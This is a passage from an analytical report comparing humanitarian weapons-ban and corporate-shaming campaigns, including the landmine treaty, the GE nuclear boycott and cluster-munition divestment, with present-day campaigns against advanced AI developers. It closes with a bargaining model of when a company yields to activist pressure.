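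The United States then backed a weaker agreement in the CCW that would have banned only older stocks. In 2011 about fifty states refused it because they feared it would make the remaining weapons seem acceptable. The CCW decides by consensus, so their refusal blocked the agreement, and this time the rule helped the campaigners. Supporters of an AI ban face much the same choice when they decide whether to back safety tests.

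Nuclear weapons were a much harder target. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, founded in 2007, wanted governments to talk about burns and radiation sickness instead of deterrence. Sympathetic states held three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, and survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave evidence. States then negotiated at the United Nations under rules that allowed a majority vote, and 122 of them voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017.

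None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in negotiating the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and none has joined it. The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join. More than 70 states have since become members, none of them nuclear-armed. Support was well past the third of all states that Finnemore and Sikkink treat as the tipping point for a new norm, but it did not include the critical states, and so far their absence has mattered more.

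Supporters of the treaty banning nuclear weapons had expected the nuclear powers not to join. They hoped the ban would still change those powers' behaviour by making nuclear weapons shameful, as they believed the landmine treaty had changed the behaviour of the United States by making landmines shameful.

### Does stigma bind states that never signed?

The American record on landmines is the best evidence that weapons campaigns can change what a state accepts. The United States had neither banned nor suspended production of antipersonnel mines, yet by 2000 it had made none for four years, according to Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines*. The army had just paid about $46 million for 13,000 Volcano antitank mines, having previously bought Volcano only as a mixture of antitank and antipersonnel mines.

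Stigma is only one possible explanation. The purchase was part of the Pentagon's response to a one-year moratorium on using antipersonnel mines, which was due to begin in February 1999 but never took effect. The United States also had about 11 million such mines in storage and may not have needed more. Campaigners helped bring about the moratorium, so they can claim some credit either way, but American law could have produced the same result without any treaty.

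Finnemore and Sikkink also cite the fact that American officials kept explaining why they needed mines in Korea, since nobody bothers to justify a practice that everyone accepts. These explanations are reasonable evidence that the officials knew about the norm, but weak evidence that it restrained them, because a government can make excuses for a weapon and still use it. If obeying a norm and making excuses for breaking it both count as evidence for the norm, very little could count against it.

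Russia, which never joined the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, has used both weapons on a large scale in its war in Ukraine. The United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in July 2023, saying that the country was running short of ordinary shells, and approved antipersonnel mines for it in November 2024. The stigma against these weapons seems to have had the most effect on governments that cared about their reputation and were not fighting a war in which the weapons would have helped.

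### Withdrawals

Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the landmine treaty on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

All five are close to Russia, and they gave similar reasons. The Polish and Baltic defence ministers said in March 2025 that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom in choosing weapons. Finland's government said it faced no immediate threat but wanted to be ready for one. Ukraine could not leave, because a country at war remains bound by the landmine treaty until the fighting ends. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the treaty does not allow this.

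American policy on landmines has changed with almost every president. Barack Obama limited their use to Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the limit in 2020 and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. In December 2025 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered an end to Biden's limit and argued that the country needed more effective weapons in a dangerous world. The Pentagon had also planned to stop using the least reliable types of cluster munitions after 2018, but it dropped the plan in November 2017 and let commanders use older stocks until it had enough replacements.

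The landmine stigma held for 28 years and has only partly worn off. About 160 states are still in the treaty. Norway chose to stay even though it also borders Russia, and its foreign minister warned that departures would weaken the stigma and make it easier for others to use mines.

The five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty had all joined late. The Baltic states became members between 2003 and 2005, around the time they entered the European Union and NATO, while Finland and Poland waited until 2012. Finnemore and Sikkink would expect latecomers to care more about fitting in than about the cause. If so, that would help explain why these governments left once they feared Russia more than their allies' disapproval.

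The norm against mines was never internalised either, since ministers could still propose bringing them back and win large majorities in parliament. None of the five states proposed leaving the treaty against chemical weapons. Chemical weapons are no more terrible than many legal weapons, as Price has argued, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade their use in war. Modern armies also have little need for them, and a stigma may last for generations if states have little reason to test it.

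### Killer robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is the closest weapons precedent for the campaigns against advanced AI. A coalition of NGOs launched it in April 2013 to ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making the decision. The coalition wanted the ban in place before armies came to depend on these weapons.

CCW members banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. The ban was narrow enough that armies could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. It would be harder to draw such a narrow ban on autonomous weapons, because a software update may be enough to turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one.

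The killer robots campaign made quick progress at first. CCW members agreed in late 2013 to discuss the subject, and some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed an open letter first published in July 2015. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, thought the campaign's prospects looked similar to those of the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns at the same stage. That comparison was generous even then, because both earlier campaigns had secured treaties within five years, the cluster munitions coalition having formed in 2003. The killer robots campaign was already in its seventh year and had not led to negotiations.

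Belfield also identified a weakness in the campaign, which had no figures on the harm these weapons did to civilians and would have none until armies deployed them. That has begun to change. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that autonomous weapons are now on the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. It also cites reports linking military AI to serious civilian harm in American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza. Those reports concern military AI in general, including software that suggests targets to human commanders, which a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover.

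The forum has been the greater obstacle. In November 2023, CCW members lost more than a day of a three-day meeting because Russia would not confirm the rules of procedure, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. They then gave a group of experts until 2026 to work on what an agreement might contain, but no mandate to negotiate one. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* describes the group's task as formulating the elements of an agreement by consensus, without prejudging what kind of agreement it would be. That wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty take part in the same talks.

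Even so, the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft text rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of their chair's remarks to delegates.

The outcome then depended on a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, which CCW members hold every five years. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked them to spend one year negotiating a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed.

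The CCW conference ended on Saturday 21 November with a promise of further talks, which are meant to produce rules within two years. The delegates left open whether those rules would be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’: UN puts off 'killer robot' rules*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the CCW's 128 members will keep talking until 2028. The Swiss chairman called the deal a major achievement for humanitarian disarmament. A diplomat from a country that wanted a treaty told reporters it was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

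A hundred countries is about half the world's states, well above the share that set off a cascade on landmines. No cascade has followed, perhaps because asking for negotiations is a much smaller commitment than giving up a weapon, and because the opponents include major arms producers, which are the critical states in this case.

Supporters could do what Canada did and negotiate elsewhere. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want governments to prepare for that. Supporters would have many sympathisers, since 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024. They could then write a strict treaty, but it might have no more effect on the armies that matter most than the nuclear ban has had.

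### Whether advanced AI fits the pattern

The landmine campaign targeted a distinct weapon with visible victims and limited military value. Other campaigns have had some of these advantages but not all.

| Weapon | Distinct object? | Victims to show? | Military value | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Almost none | Low | Ban agreed by consensus, 1995 |
| Antipersonnel mines | Yes | Many | Limited | Ban, 1997; five states have left |
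| Cluster munitions | Mostly | Many | Moderate | Ban with exemptions, 2008; one state has left |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Many | Very high | Ban, 2017, without any nuclear-armed state |
| Autonomous weapons | Hard to define | Few until recently | High | Talks until 2028 |

Military value seems to matter most in whether states accept a ban. States banned blinding lasers when there were hardly any victims, but no nuclear power has joined the 2017 treaty despite the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Five cases can't prove much, however, and campaigners can sometimes change how useful a weapon appears. The Red Cross study gave officers a reason to doubt that they needed landmines.

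Advanced AI does badly on all three counts. A model is a computer file, and the same file can draft a letter, find a flaw in a bank's software or help a general plan an attack. The data centres that train the largest models are easier to find and count, so negotiators might do better to limit those. They would still have to set a size limit and keep revising it as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

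The attack on Hugging Face damaged a company's systems but left no maimed victims whom campaigners could photograph, and human extinction would leave no one to persuade with such evidence. Campaigners who warn of extinction are asking governments to act on a long chain of reasoning, and Finnemore and Sikkink would expect that kind of appeal to spread poorly between countries. A child harmed by a chatbot fits their account much better, which may help explain why groups that worry about extinction also campaign about companion apps.

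Governments also want AI for far more than war. Unlike landmines, AI could make a country richer, and voters use it for everyday tasks such as homework. A state that gave up the most capable systems might lose economic growth and medical research as well as a military advantage, so it would worry even more about rivals that refused to do the same.

Some conditions favor the campaigners. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, reviewed campaigns from landmines to nuclear weapons and found that they benefited from uncertainty about policy and from the chance to redefine the issue. Governments are uncertain about AI. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so a ban on it, unlike a ban on existing weapons, would not require any state to give up something it already has.

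Campaigners can also question the military value of superintelligence. A weapon that its owner cannot control endangers the owner, so a general who believed superintelligence would be uncontrollable would have no reason to want it. Campaigners don't yet have evidence strong enough to convince most generals. The Red Cross could draw on half a century of wars in which armies had used mines, but there is no such record for superintelligence.

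## How weapons campaigns put pressure on manufacturers

Campaigners organised a boycott of General Electric over its work on nuclear weapons. During the later negotiations for the landmine treaty, other campaigners in the United States wrote to the companies whose parts went into the mines. Groups then tried to embarrass the banks and pension funds that invested in makers of cluster munitions. Each campaign could name companies that had left the business, but it is less certain that the campaigns caused them to leave, since they usually had commercial reasons as well.

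### Naming the landmine makers

No American company made an antipersonnel mine from beginning to end. The Pentagon would hire one large contractor, which bought parts from many smaller firms, and workers often assembled the mines in government-owned factories. The public had never heard of most of the suppliers, and some suppliers said they did not know where their parts ended up.

Human Rights Watch's researchers traced the suppliers of mine parts mainly through a lawsuit. The court papers included invoices from Accudyne, a mine maker in Wisconsin, and one showed that Accudyne had received 6,005 electronic parts from Allen-Bradley in April 1990 for Volcano mines. The researchers also searched a commercial database of Pentagon contracts and filed freedom of information requests. Their report, *Exposing the Source* (1997), named 47 companies in 23 states, more than twice as many as the Pentagon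 had acknowledged.

Before publishing, Human Rights Watch wrote to every company to say that it was on the list. It warned them that a coalition of more than a hundred groups would soon publicise the list to stigmatise mine makers and would ask shareholders to act. Any company that promised by a given date to stay out of mine production would instead be named among those that had made "the moral and humanitarian decision" to do so. When companies denied any involvement, Human Rights Watch sent them copies of the invoices.

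Seventeen companies renounced future work on antipersonnel mines, seventeen declined in writing and thirteen did not answer in writing. A year later, *Fields of Nightmares* (Hogendoorn, 1998) counted nineteen that had renounced it, sixteen that had refused and twelve that had not responded.

Motorola was the first manufacturer to give way. In 1995 a film crew in Cambodia recorded a Khmer Rouge guerrilla taking the cap off a Chinese mine with a Motorola chip inside, and the company began to investigate its exports. In May 1996 Human Rights Watch told Motorola that its parts were also in two American mine systems, which an internal audit confirmed. That July Motorola promised to do everything reasonably possible to avoid knowingly selling any part intended for an antipersonnel mine, and it sent its plants a forty-page manual on the new policy.

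Many of the other companies then copied Motorola's wording, so small electronics firms no longer had to work out for themselves what they could safely promise. The promise was modest, because a company that sells through dealers can truthfully say it does not know who uses its parts. If the factory had bought Motorola's chip from a dealer, the promise would probably not have kept it out of the Chinese mine.

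Dyno Nobel, an explosives company in Utah, at first said that it might supply mine parts again in "unforeseeable and demonstrably legitimate" circumstances. The Norwegian government owned most of its parent company, and Norway had banned mine production at home. Norwegian journalists asked the government whether it would let an American subsidiary get around the ban. Within days Dyno Nobel promised Human Rights Watch that it would never make mine components.

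### Why some mine makers refused

The companies that declined included Alliant Techsystems, Raytheon, Lockheed Martin and General Electric. Alliant had the most to lose. It had won $336 million of contracts for antitank and antipersonnel mines between 1985 and 1995, and its subsidiary Accudyne had received about $150 million more. Alliant's chief executive argued that American mines, which destroy themselves after a set time, were not maiming civilians, and that campaigners should stigmatise governments that broke the laws of war.

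Money does not explain the other refusals. Human Rights Watch did not think mines brought in a significant share of any American company's income. It also believed that nobody had made antipersonnel mines in the United States since November 1996, and the Pentagon had no plans to buy any until at least 2004. A promise to stop would therefore have cost Raytheon about as little as it cost Motorola.

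These companies disliked making the promise in public. Raytheon had already sold the business that once supplied transistors for mines, but it told Human Rights Watch that it did not generally renounce lines of work. AAI, a defence contractor in Maryland, wrote that it did not make mines or intend to, but when Human Rights Watch thanked it, AAI asked to be left off the list of companies that had renounced them. A contractor that gives up one weapon on moral grounds may have to explain why it still makes the others, and it may annoy the Pentagon, its main customer. Both risks were much smaller for Motorola.

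This explanation does not fit every case. Hughes Aircraft and Olin Ordnance were defence companies, and both said they would stay out of mines. Vishay, which made ordinary electronic components, refused and hinted that it might sue. General Electric, the best-known name on the list, also refused. Tecnovar, an Italian mine maker, had told Human Rights Watch that General Electric's subsidiaries supplied it with enough plastic and rubber for 1.6 million antipersonnel mines between 1979 and 1993. General Electric replied that it knew of no active contracts or current direct sales, and it would not discuss the past or make any promise about the future.

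The companies' letters are better evidence of what they promised than of why they promised it. Some executives wrote that they were grateful to have learned about the problem, and they may have meant it. They may also have been pleased to get public praise for giving up work they were no longer being offered. Nobody can tell whether they would have refused new orders, because the Pentagon did not offer them any in the years that followed.

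### The boycott of General Electric

INFACT, a Boston group known for its boycott of Nestlé over infant formula, began a campaign against a dozen nuclear weapons makers in 1984. It then focused on General Electric, which worked on more nuclear weapons systems than any other company and, unlike most arms makers, sold refrigerators and light bulbs to the public. The boycott began on 12 June 1986. The Los Angeles Times article *Boycott Launched to Halt GE Nuclear Arms Production* describes a television advertisement in which milk cartons in a General Electric refrigerator are marked "RADIATION DANGER". A company spokesman replied that supporting the government's defence work was the right thing to do.

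INFACT asked consumers to sign pledges. By January 1989 more than 270,000 had done so, according to Multinational Monitor's *The Dark Side of GE* (1989), while INFACT estimated that over 3 million people were taking part, a figure it later raised to 4 million. The pledge count is the better figure, though signing a pledge is much easier than remembering it when shopping. The campaign's later claims need even more caution. In Don't Bank on the Bomb's interview *Compelling a Corporation to End Its Involvement in Nuclear Weapons Production*, INFACT's director said that 18 million people took part in the events that launched the boycott, which would have been about one American in thirteen.

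Hospitals mattered more to the boycott than households. A scanner could cost over a million dollars, so one hospital that chose another supplier did as much damage as thousands of people switching light bulb brands. Many hospitals belonged to religious orders or churches that already opposed nuclear weapons. Multinational Monitor's *GE Can Be Beat* (2001), an interview with INFACT's then director, Kathryn Mulvey, explains that the campaign also wanted to cause friction inside the company, where people who sold life-saving equipment now had to answer for bombs that another division helped to make. Mulvey said that GE's chief executive, Jack Welch, flew to Philadelphia by helicopter to talk to religious orders that supported the boycott.

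### How much the boycott cost

INFACT's estimates of GE's lost medical sales kept rising. The trade magazine article *Oscar kicks up GE boycott effort* (Diagnostic Imaging, 1992) reports that INFACT claimed losses of $2.76 million at five hospitals in 1989 and $43 million at 34 hospitals by April 1992. The figure was $50.5 million when the boycott ended in April 1993. Mulvey put the documented losses at $75 million or more in 2001, and *Boycott stops GE’s nuclear weapons business* (1993), on the website of Corporate Accountability, which INFACT became, gives over $100 million. No hospital could have joined the boycott after it ended, although some may have admitted later that they had taken part.

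FAIR's *The GE Boycott* includes another number that does not fit this series. In it, a guest on NBC, which General Electric owned, recalls telling a janitor at the network in November 1990 that the company had reportedly lost $60 million, mostly from hospitals. That is more than INFACT itself claimed seventeen months later.

Some evidence comes from outside the campaign. Diagnostic Imaging's *GE boycott ends, victory declared* notes that some hospitals said publicly that they had bought elsewhere because of the boycott. But INFACT did not name all the hospitals on its list, and the sales it broke down by type of machine add up to only about $36 million. The medical division's revenue was about $3.5 billion a year. Even $100 million in lost sales, spread over the boycott's seven years, would have been less than half of one per cent of that revenue. Mulvey believes the true loss was in the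 hundreds of millions, because many hospitals could not publicise what they had done, but outsiders cannot check this.

Campaigners also cite General Electric's increased spending on image advertising, but their figures differ. Mulvey said it rose by 400% in the first four years of the campaign. Hartung, in *Corporate accountability & the military-industrial complex*, gives a 300% rise between 1984 and 1987, but more than half of that period had passed before the boycott began. The company may well have advertised more because of its critics, but these figures do not establish that.

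### Why General Electric sold

In November 1992 General Electric agreed to sell its aerospace business, which included its nuclear weapons work, to Martin Marietta for $3.05 billion. INFACT declared victory, but General Electric called the sale a business decision.

The company's explanation is plausible. The Cold War had ended, the Pentagon was cutting its budget, and Martin Marietta's chairman said that defence companies had to merge to survive, according to Deseret News' *Martin Marietta agrees to buy GE Aerospace* (1992). Welch's well-known rule was to keep only businesses that were, or could become, first or second in their market. *Aerospace Unit Sale Illustrates GE's Modus Operandi* (Kramer, 1992) notes that in 1987 General Electric had sold a consumer electronics unit with more than $3 billion in annual sales, though no boycott had targeted that business. A General Electric spokesman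 acknowledged that the aerospace sale was related to the outlook for defence.

Campaigners can reply that the company was leaving a profitable business. *Martin Marietta Reportedly to Acquire Part of GE Aerospace Division* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) reports that the division made a profit of $655 million in 1991. Mulvey said analysts had expected General Electric to win a growing share of a shrinking market if it stayed. In her view, its decision to leave anyway shows that the boycott had changed the balance of costs and benefits.

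But the profit figure also makes it harder to believe that lost medical sales drove the decision. The largest specific claim is that the boycott cost the company about $14 million a year in sales, only part of which would have been profit. No sensible executive would give up $655 million a year to recover that. The boycott may also have made the sale more attractive by taking up senior managers' time and by embarrassing the company when INFACT's film about it won an Academy Award. The end of the Cold War still seems the more important cause, since it changed the prospects of the whole industry and Martin Marietta's chairman gave the same reason for buying.

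The work also continued under a new owner. Supporters of the boycott could have known this by January 1993, when *General Electric on parole* (Burch, 1993) reported that Martin Marietta had taken over the production of nuclear weapons components. It also reported that General Electric had not met another of the campaign's demands, to stop lobbying for new weapons. INFACT ended the boycott three months later, when the sale closed.

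One of General Electric's most important jobs had been running a government plant at Pinellas, Florida, where workers made neutron generators, which help set off nuclear explosions. EECAP's *Pinellas Plant* lists General Electric as the contractor until 1992, followed until 1997 by a unit of Lockheed Martin, the company that Martin Marietta later became part of. The government announced in 1994 that it would close the plant. It still expected Lockheed Martin to go on making neutron generators in New Mexico, according to *Plant Closures, Reindustrialization and Privatization*.

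General Electric also kept some ties to the weapons industry. It took $1 billion of the sale price in Martin Marietta preferred stock, along with two board seats, and held the stock until a later swap with Lockheed Martin. The Los Angeles Times article *GE to Swap Preferred Stock for Lockheed Martin Units* valued that swap at $2.8 billion. The boycott had helped move General Electric out of nuclear weapons, though how much is unclear, but it is hard to identify any weapon that the United States did not build as a result.

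### Shaming investors in cluster munitions

Most arms makers sell nothing that a household or hospital could boycott, so campaigners against cluster munitions focused on the companies' shareholders and lenders. From 2009 the Dutch peace group PAX published a regular report, *Worldwide Investments in Cluster Munitions*. It identified companies that made the weapons or their key components and listed the banks, insurers and pension funds that had invested in those companies. It also had a "Hall of Fame" for institutions with a policy of avoiding such companies, and a list of runners-up whose policies had gaps.

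Even a pension fund that cared little about bombs would not want its members to read that their savings were paying for them. It could usually get off a campaign's list of investors by selling a few shares, at almost no cost to its returns. By 2017, 88 institutions had adopted policies against investing in cluster bomb producers and ten countries had outlawed such investments, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*.

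The effect on the manufacturer is less direct. When an investor sells existing shares, another investor buys them and the company loses no cash. A bank that refuses a new loan does withhold money, though another bank may offer it. So although PAX's project leader said that without money there could be no production, divestment probably works more by damaging a company's reputation, or by making its managers tired of answering questions about a small product, than by depriving it of money.

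Textron, the last American manufacturer of complete cluster munitions, was the campaign's main American target. It made the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb that scatters smaller explosives designed to seek out vehicles. In August 2016 the company announced that it would stop making the weapon, and it completed its last delivery in 2017.

Textron said it decided to stop making cluster bombs partly because orders had fallen. In a regulatory filing, it also said that sales depended on foreign buyers and that the political environment had made it difficult to get approval from the president's administration and Congress. The decision was also part of a wider restructuring. Business Standard's *Last US cluster bomb maker to cease production* reports that a company spokesman still defended the bomb as a "smart, reliable" weapon.

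The politics had changed because Saudi Arabia used Textron's cluster munitions in Yemen in 2015, and Human Rights Watch's researchers found bomblets there that had failed to explode. American policy allowed exports only of cluster munitions that failed less than 1% of the time, and Textron's was the only one that the government said met this standard. The United States had not budgeted money to buy any since 2007, so Textron's cluster-munition business depended on exports. *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* (Abramson and Jensen, 2016) describes what followed. In May 2016 the press reported that Barack Obama's administration had suspended transfers of the weapons to Saudi Arabia. In June the House of Representatives came within twelve votes of barring the use of federal funds to authorise such transfers. In July Quakers and other peace activists protested at a Textron plant in Massachusetts,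 and at the end of August Textron said it would stop producing cluster munitions.

PAX thought pressure from the financial sector had also influenced Textron. It may have, but financial institutions still had nearly $12.5 billion invested in the company around the time of the announcement. Human Rights Watch's *Statement during Open Society Foundations event* (2016) gives more weight to the international treaty, the suspended Saudi sales and the close vote in Congress. On this account, campaigners deserve a good deal of credit, but more for finding unexploded bomblets in Yemen than for lobbying banks, because their evidence helped persuade a government to block the sales that Textron depended on.

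Two other companies show how much stigma alone can achieve. Orbital ATK, which made a key component of Textron's bomb, wrote to PAX and several investors to say it had stopped. It evidently wanted to be off the list, but its only known customer for the component was leaving the business anyway. Northrop Grumman later bought Orbital ATK and inherited a government contract to test how well stored cluster munitions were ageing. In 2021 it decided to leave that contract, and its chief executive mentioned human rights, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Contractor Distances Itself from Cluster Munitions*. The government still wanted the work done, so falling demand cannot explain the decision, but the contract was tiny for a company of Northrop Grumman's size.

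### Nuclear weapons and military AI

PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons use the same method in their *Don't Bank on the Bomb* reports. For a few years the method seemed to work. Muñoz wrote in *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry* that the number of institutions with significant investments in nuclear weapons makers had dropped by a quarter since the treaty banning the weapons took effect in 2021.

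Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Investing in the Arms Race*, published in April 2026, found that the number of investors had risen from 260 to 301 since the previous edition. They held more than $709 billion in shares and bonds of 25 companies and had provided just under $300 billion in loans and underwriting. The value of the shares and bonds had increased by over $195 billion. Rising share prices may account for some of that increase, and the previous edition covered only 24 companies, but neither explains the 41 additional investors.

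The stigma against nuclear weapons makers weakened at about the same time as the stigma against landmines, and for similar reasons, which campaigners trace to rearmament. Beyond Nuclear's *New Don't Bank on the Bomb* says that arms producers and officials, including former NATO leaders, have encouraged private investors to put money into weapons companies. A fund that avoided these companies gave up little profit in 2021 but a lot by 2025, when politicians were also telling investors that defence was a responsible investment.

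In 2019 PAX turned to technology companies. Its survey *Don't Be Evil?* assessed 50 of them in twelve countries on whether they were developing technology that could be useful in autonomous weapons, whether they worked on related military projects, and whether they had promised not to contribute to such weapons. PAX rated 21 companies as a high concern, including Amazon and Microsoft, 22 as a medium concern, and seven as examples of best practice. Google was one of the seven, having responded to employee protests against a Pentagon project called Maven by promising not to design AI for weapons.

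Assessing AI companies was harder than tracing parts for landmines. Human Rights Watch could show a landmine supplier an invoice with the company's name on it. Software that recognises objects in photographs, however, may help a drone find a target or help someone sort personal photos, so PAX had to judge companies largely by what they might do and what they said they would not do. Such judgments can go out of date quickly, as when Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025.

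### What the successes had in common

None of the companies that left depended on the weapons business. Motorola sold very few of its chips for mines. By Mulvey's estimate, nuclear weapons had fallen from about 11% of General Electric's revenue to about 4% shortly before the sale. Textron had many other products. Alliant, which earned more from mines than any other company, refused to give them up. A campaign can make a sideline cost a company more than it earns, but it would need far more leverage to do the same to the company's main business.

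Demand was also weak or falling in all three cases. The Pentagon had nearly finished buying mines when Motorola made its promise, the defence budget was shrinking when General Electric sold, and Textron could not get approval for exports. This makes it difficult to separate the campaigners' influence from the market's. It also suggests that campaigners should watch for times when a company already doubts that a product is worth making. Human Rights Watch and its allies went further with Textron by helping to reduce demand themselves.

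Specific demands helped campaigns. A company could tell whether it had stopped selling parts for antipersonnel mines, and outsiders had some chance of finding out. General Electric could satisfy INFACT's demand about production with a single sale, while the demand that it stop promoting nuclear weapons was vaguer and went unmet. Campaigners also did best when they found someone whose approval the company needed more than the public's, such as a government that owned shares in it or had to approve its exports.

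OpenAI and Anthropic look more like Alliant than Motorola in these respects, since advanced AI is their main business and demand for it is growing fast. Google and Meta have other sources of income, but both treat AI as central to their future. A developer that left the field might do what General Electric did and sell the business to a competitor, including its models, chips and staff. Campaigners who only wanted that company to behave better could count this as a success, but it would do little to reassure those who fear the technology itself.

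## Why pressure on companies works differently from pressure on states

Alliant stood to lose far more than Motorola by giving in to the landmine campaigners, and it refused. In *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, Baron and Diermeier (2005) turned this kind of calculation into a formal theory of private politics, their term for activists' attempts to change a company's conduct without going through a legislature, regulator or court. Many activists choose this route because industry can easily block them in government. Michael Brune, who ran the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an American environmental group, said that companies had been more responsive to public opinion than certain legislatures.

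### A bargaining model

In Baron and Diermeier's theory, a campaign consists of a demand, a reward for meeting it and a harm for refusing. The company gives in if its profit after complying, plus the reward, would be at least as large as its present profit minus the harm. Baron and Diermeier compare this to extortion, because the company ends up worse off whether it complies or refuses. The reward is usually small. The Rainforest Action Network doubted that its praise helped companies, so it relied on threats to their reputations.

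Leaving out the reward gives a simple rule. A company yields when

q × H > C + L

- H is the harm that a continued campaign could do to the company.
- q is the chance that the campaign actually does it.
- C is what complying would cost even if every rival complied too.
- L is the extra business the company would lose to rivals who do not comply.

Suppose a company has sales of $10 billion a year, and campaigners want it to stop developing new versions of one product for a year. It may keep selling the current version. If every rival stopped too, some customers would put off buying, and the company would lose a tenth of the product's sales. If the rivals carried on, it would lose another two-fifths. The campaign has a one-in-four chance of costing the company $200 million, so q × H is $50 million. (The example treats every lost sale as a pure loss and ignores the money saved on research.)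 The answer depends on how much of the company's business the product makes up:

| | Product worth 0.5% of revenue | Product worth 95% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of the product | $50 million | $9.5 billion |
| C | $5 million | $950 million |
| L | $20 million | $3.8 billion |
| C + L | $25 million | $4.75 billion |
| q × H | $50 million | $50 million |
| Result | The company yields | The company resists |

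The campaign would have to be 95 times as threatening to move the company that depends on the product. Better organisation would not be enough, because even the certainty of $200 million in damage would be far too small a threat.

In practice, q depends on whether executives think the activists will keep campaigning. RAN expected each campaign to take three to five years and cost $1 million a year, and its campaign against two Mitsubishi companies lasted eight years.

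H should include only the harm that the company can avoid by yielding. Baron and Diermeier point out that another group may still target a company that changes its conduct early. Trazzi would presumably stop marching on a chief executive who signed his pledge, but Stop AI would still hold sit-ins at the company's entrance. The more groups with different demands, the less a company gains by satisfying one of them.

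Activists also prefer targets that seem likely to give in. When RAN wanted an American carmaker to do more about climate change, it chose Ford over General Motors, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford sold most of its cars under one name, and its chairman, Bill Ford, had a reputation as an environmentalist. Similar reasoning may explain why so many protesters gather outside Anthropic, whose chief executive says he shares some of their fears. This preference gives companies a bad incentive to look impossible to persuade, since that is one way to avoid a campaign.

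### What researchers found about boycotts and shaming

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied why some boycotted companies concede and others do not. He drew his sample from boycotts of large listed corporations reported in five American newspapers between 1990 and 2005. NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* reports that 53 of the 144 companies, about 37%, conceded. The sample omits boycotts that the newspapers ignored, which probably failed more often, so the true success rate is likely lower.

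King found that boycotts were more likely to succeed when they attracted a lot of press coverage, especially if the company's reputation and sales had already suffered. *Do Boycotts Work?*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, quotes him as saying that the typical boycott "doesn't have much impact on sales revenue". But in a sample of 133 boycotts against 177 companies, the average share price fell by half a per cent after the announcement and by 0.7% for each further day of national coverage, according to the Kellogg School of Management. King (2011) also found that market disruption had only a marginal effect on later coverage, while continued coverage made the disruption worse.

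Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and then dropped to around $1.3 trillion within two weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A boycott usually lowers a company's value by half a per cent, which for Anthropic would have been about $6.5 billion in late November 2026. Investors would hardly notice that among swings of this size. QuitGPT has a different difficulty, because OpenAI has no listed shares.

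Shaming may hurt sales more than King's findings suggest. *How does "naming and shaming" by Social Movements influence corporations?* (2014) describes a study in which Tim Bartley and Curtis Child measured how anti-sweatshop campaigns affected the sales, share prices and reputations of American companies between 1993 and 2000. Soule (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, says that sales fell by 4.7% after these campaigns. She was arguing the "yes" side, but the figure is plausible for clothes because shoppers can easily switch brands.

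Bartley and Child also looked at which of 151 large clothing, textile and shoe companies activists had named. Activists could credibly have accused nearly all such companies of benefiting from sweatshops, but they mostly chose visible ones with good reputations, which had more to lose.

A 4.7% fall in sales would cost the hypothetical company $470 million. That loss would easily make it change a minor product, but it is only half of C for the company that depends on one product. A campaign as damaging as those against sweatshops would therefore not stop that company's development work, even if every rival stopped too.

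The evidence on animal testing supports the same conclusion. Baron and Diermeier cite research finding that People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals succeeded against cosmetics companies but failed against drug companies. They attribute the difference to how easily the public can take part, since shoppers choose their own cosmetics but not their prescription drugs. It probably also mattered that drug companies would find it much harder to manage without animal tests.

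Companies can also try to reduce H without incurring C. McDonnell and King describe boycotted firms that publicised their good works without mentioning the activists' complaint. This tactic dilutes the bad publicity without conceding anything to the activists.

### The logic of a conditional pause

After Citigroup agreed to RAN's demands about the projects it financed, its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to telephone RAN's next two targets, Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, and urge them to do the same. RAN accepted the offer. Once Citigroup had taken on the cost of meeting the demands, it was better off if its rivals did too.

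A conditional pause uses the same interest from the start. Because no company stops alone, L should be close to zero. In the example, this cuts the cost to the company that depends on one product from $4.75 billion to $950 million. That is still nineteen times the loss the campaign can threaten, so the demand cannot succeed by pressure alone.

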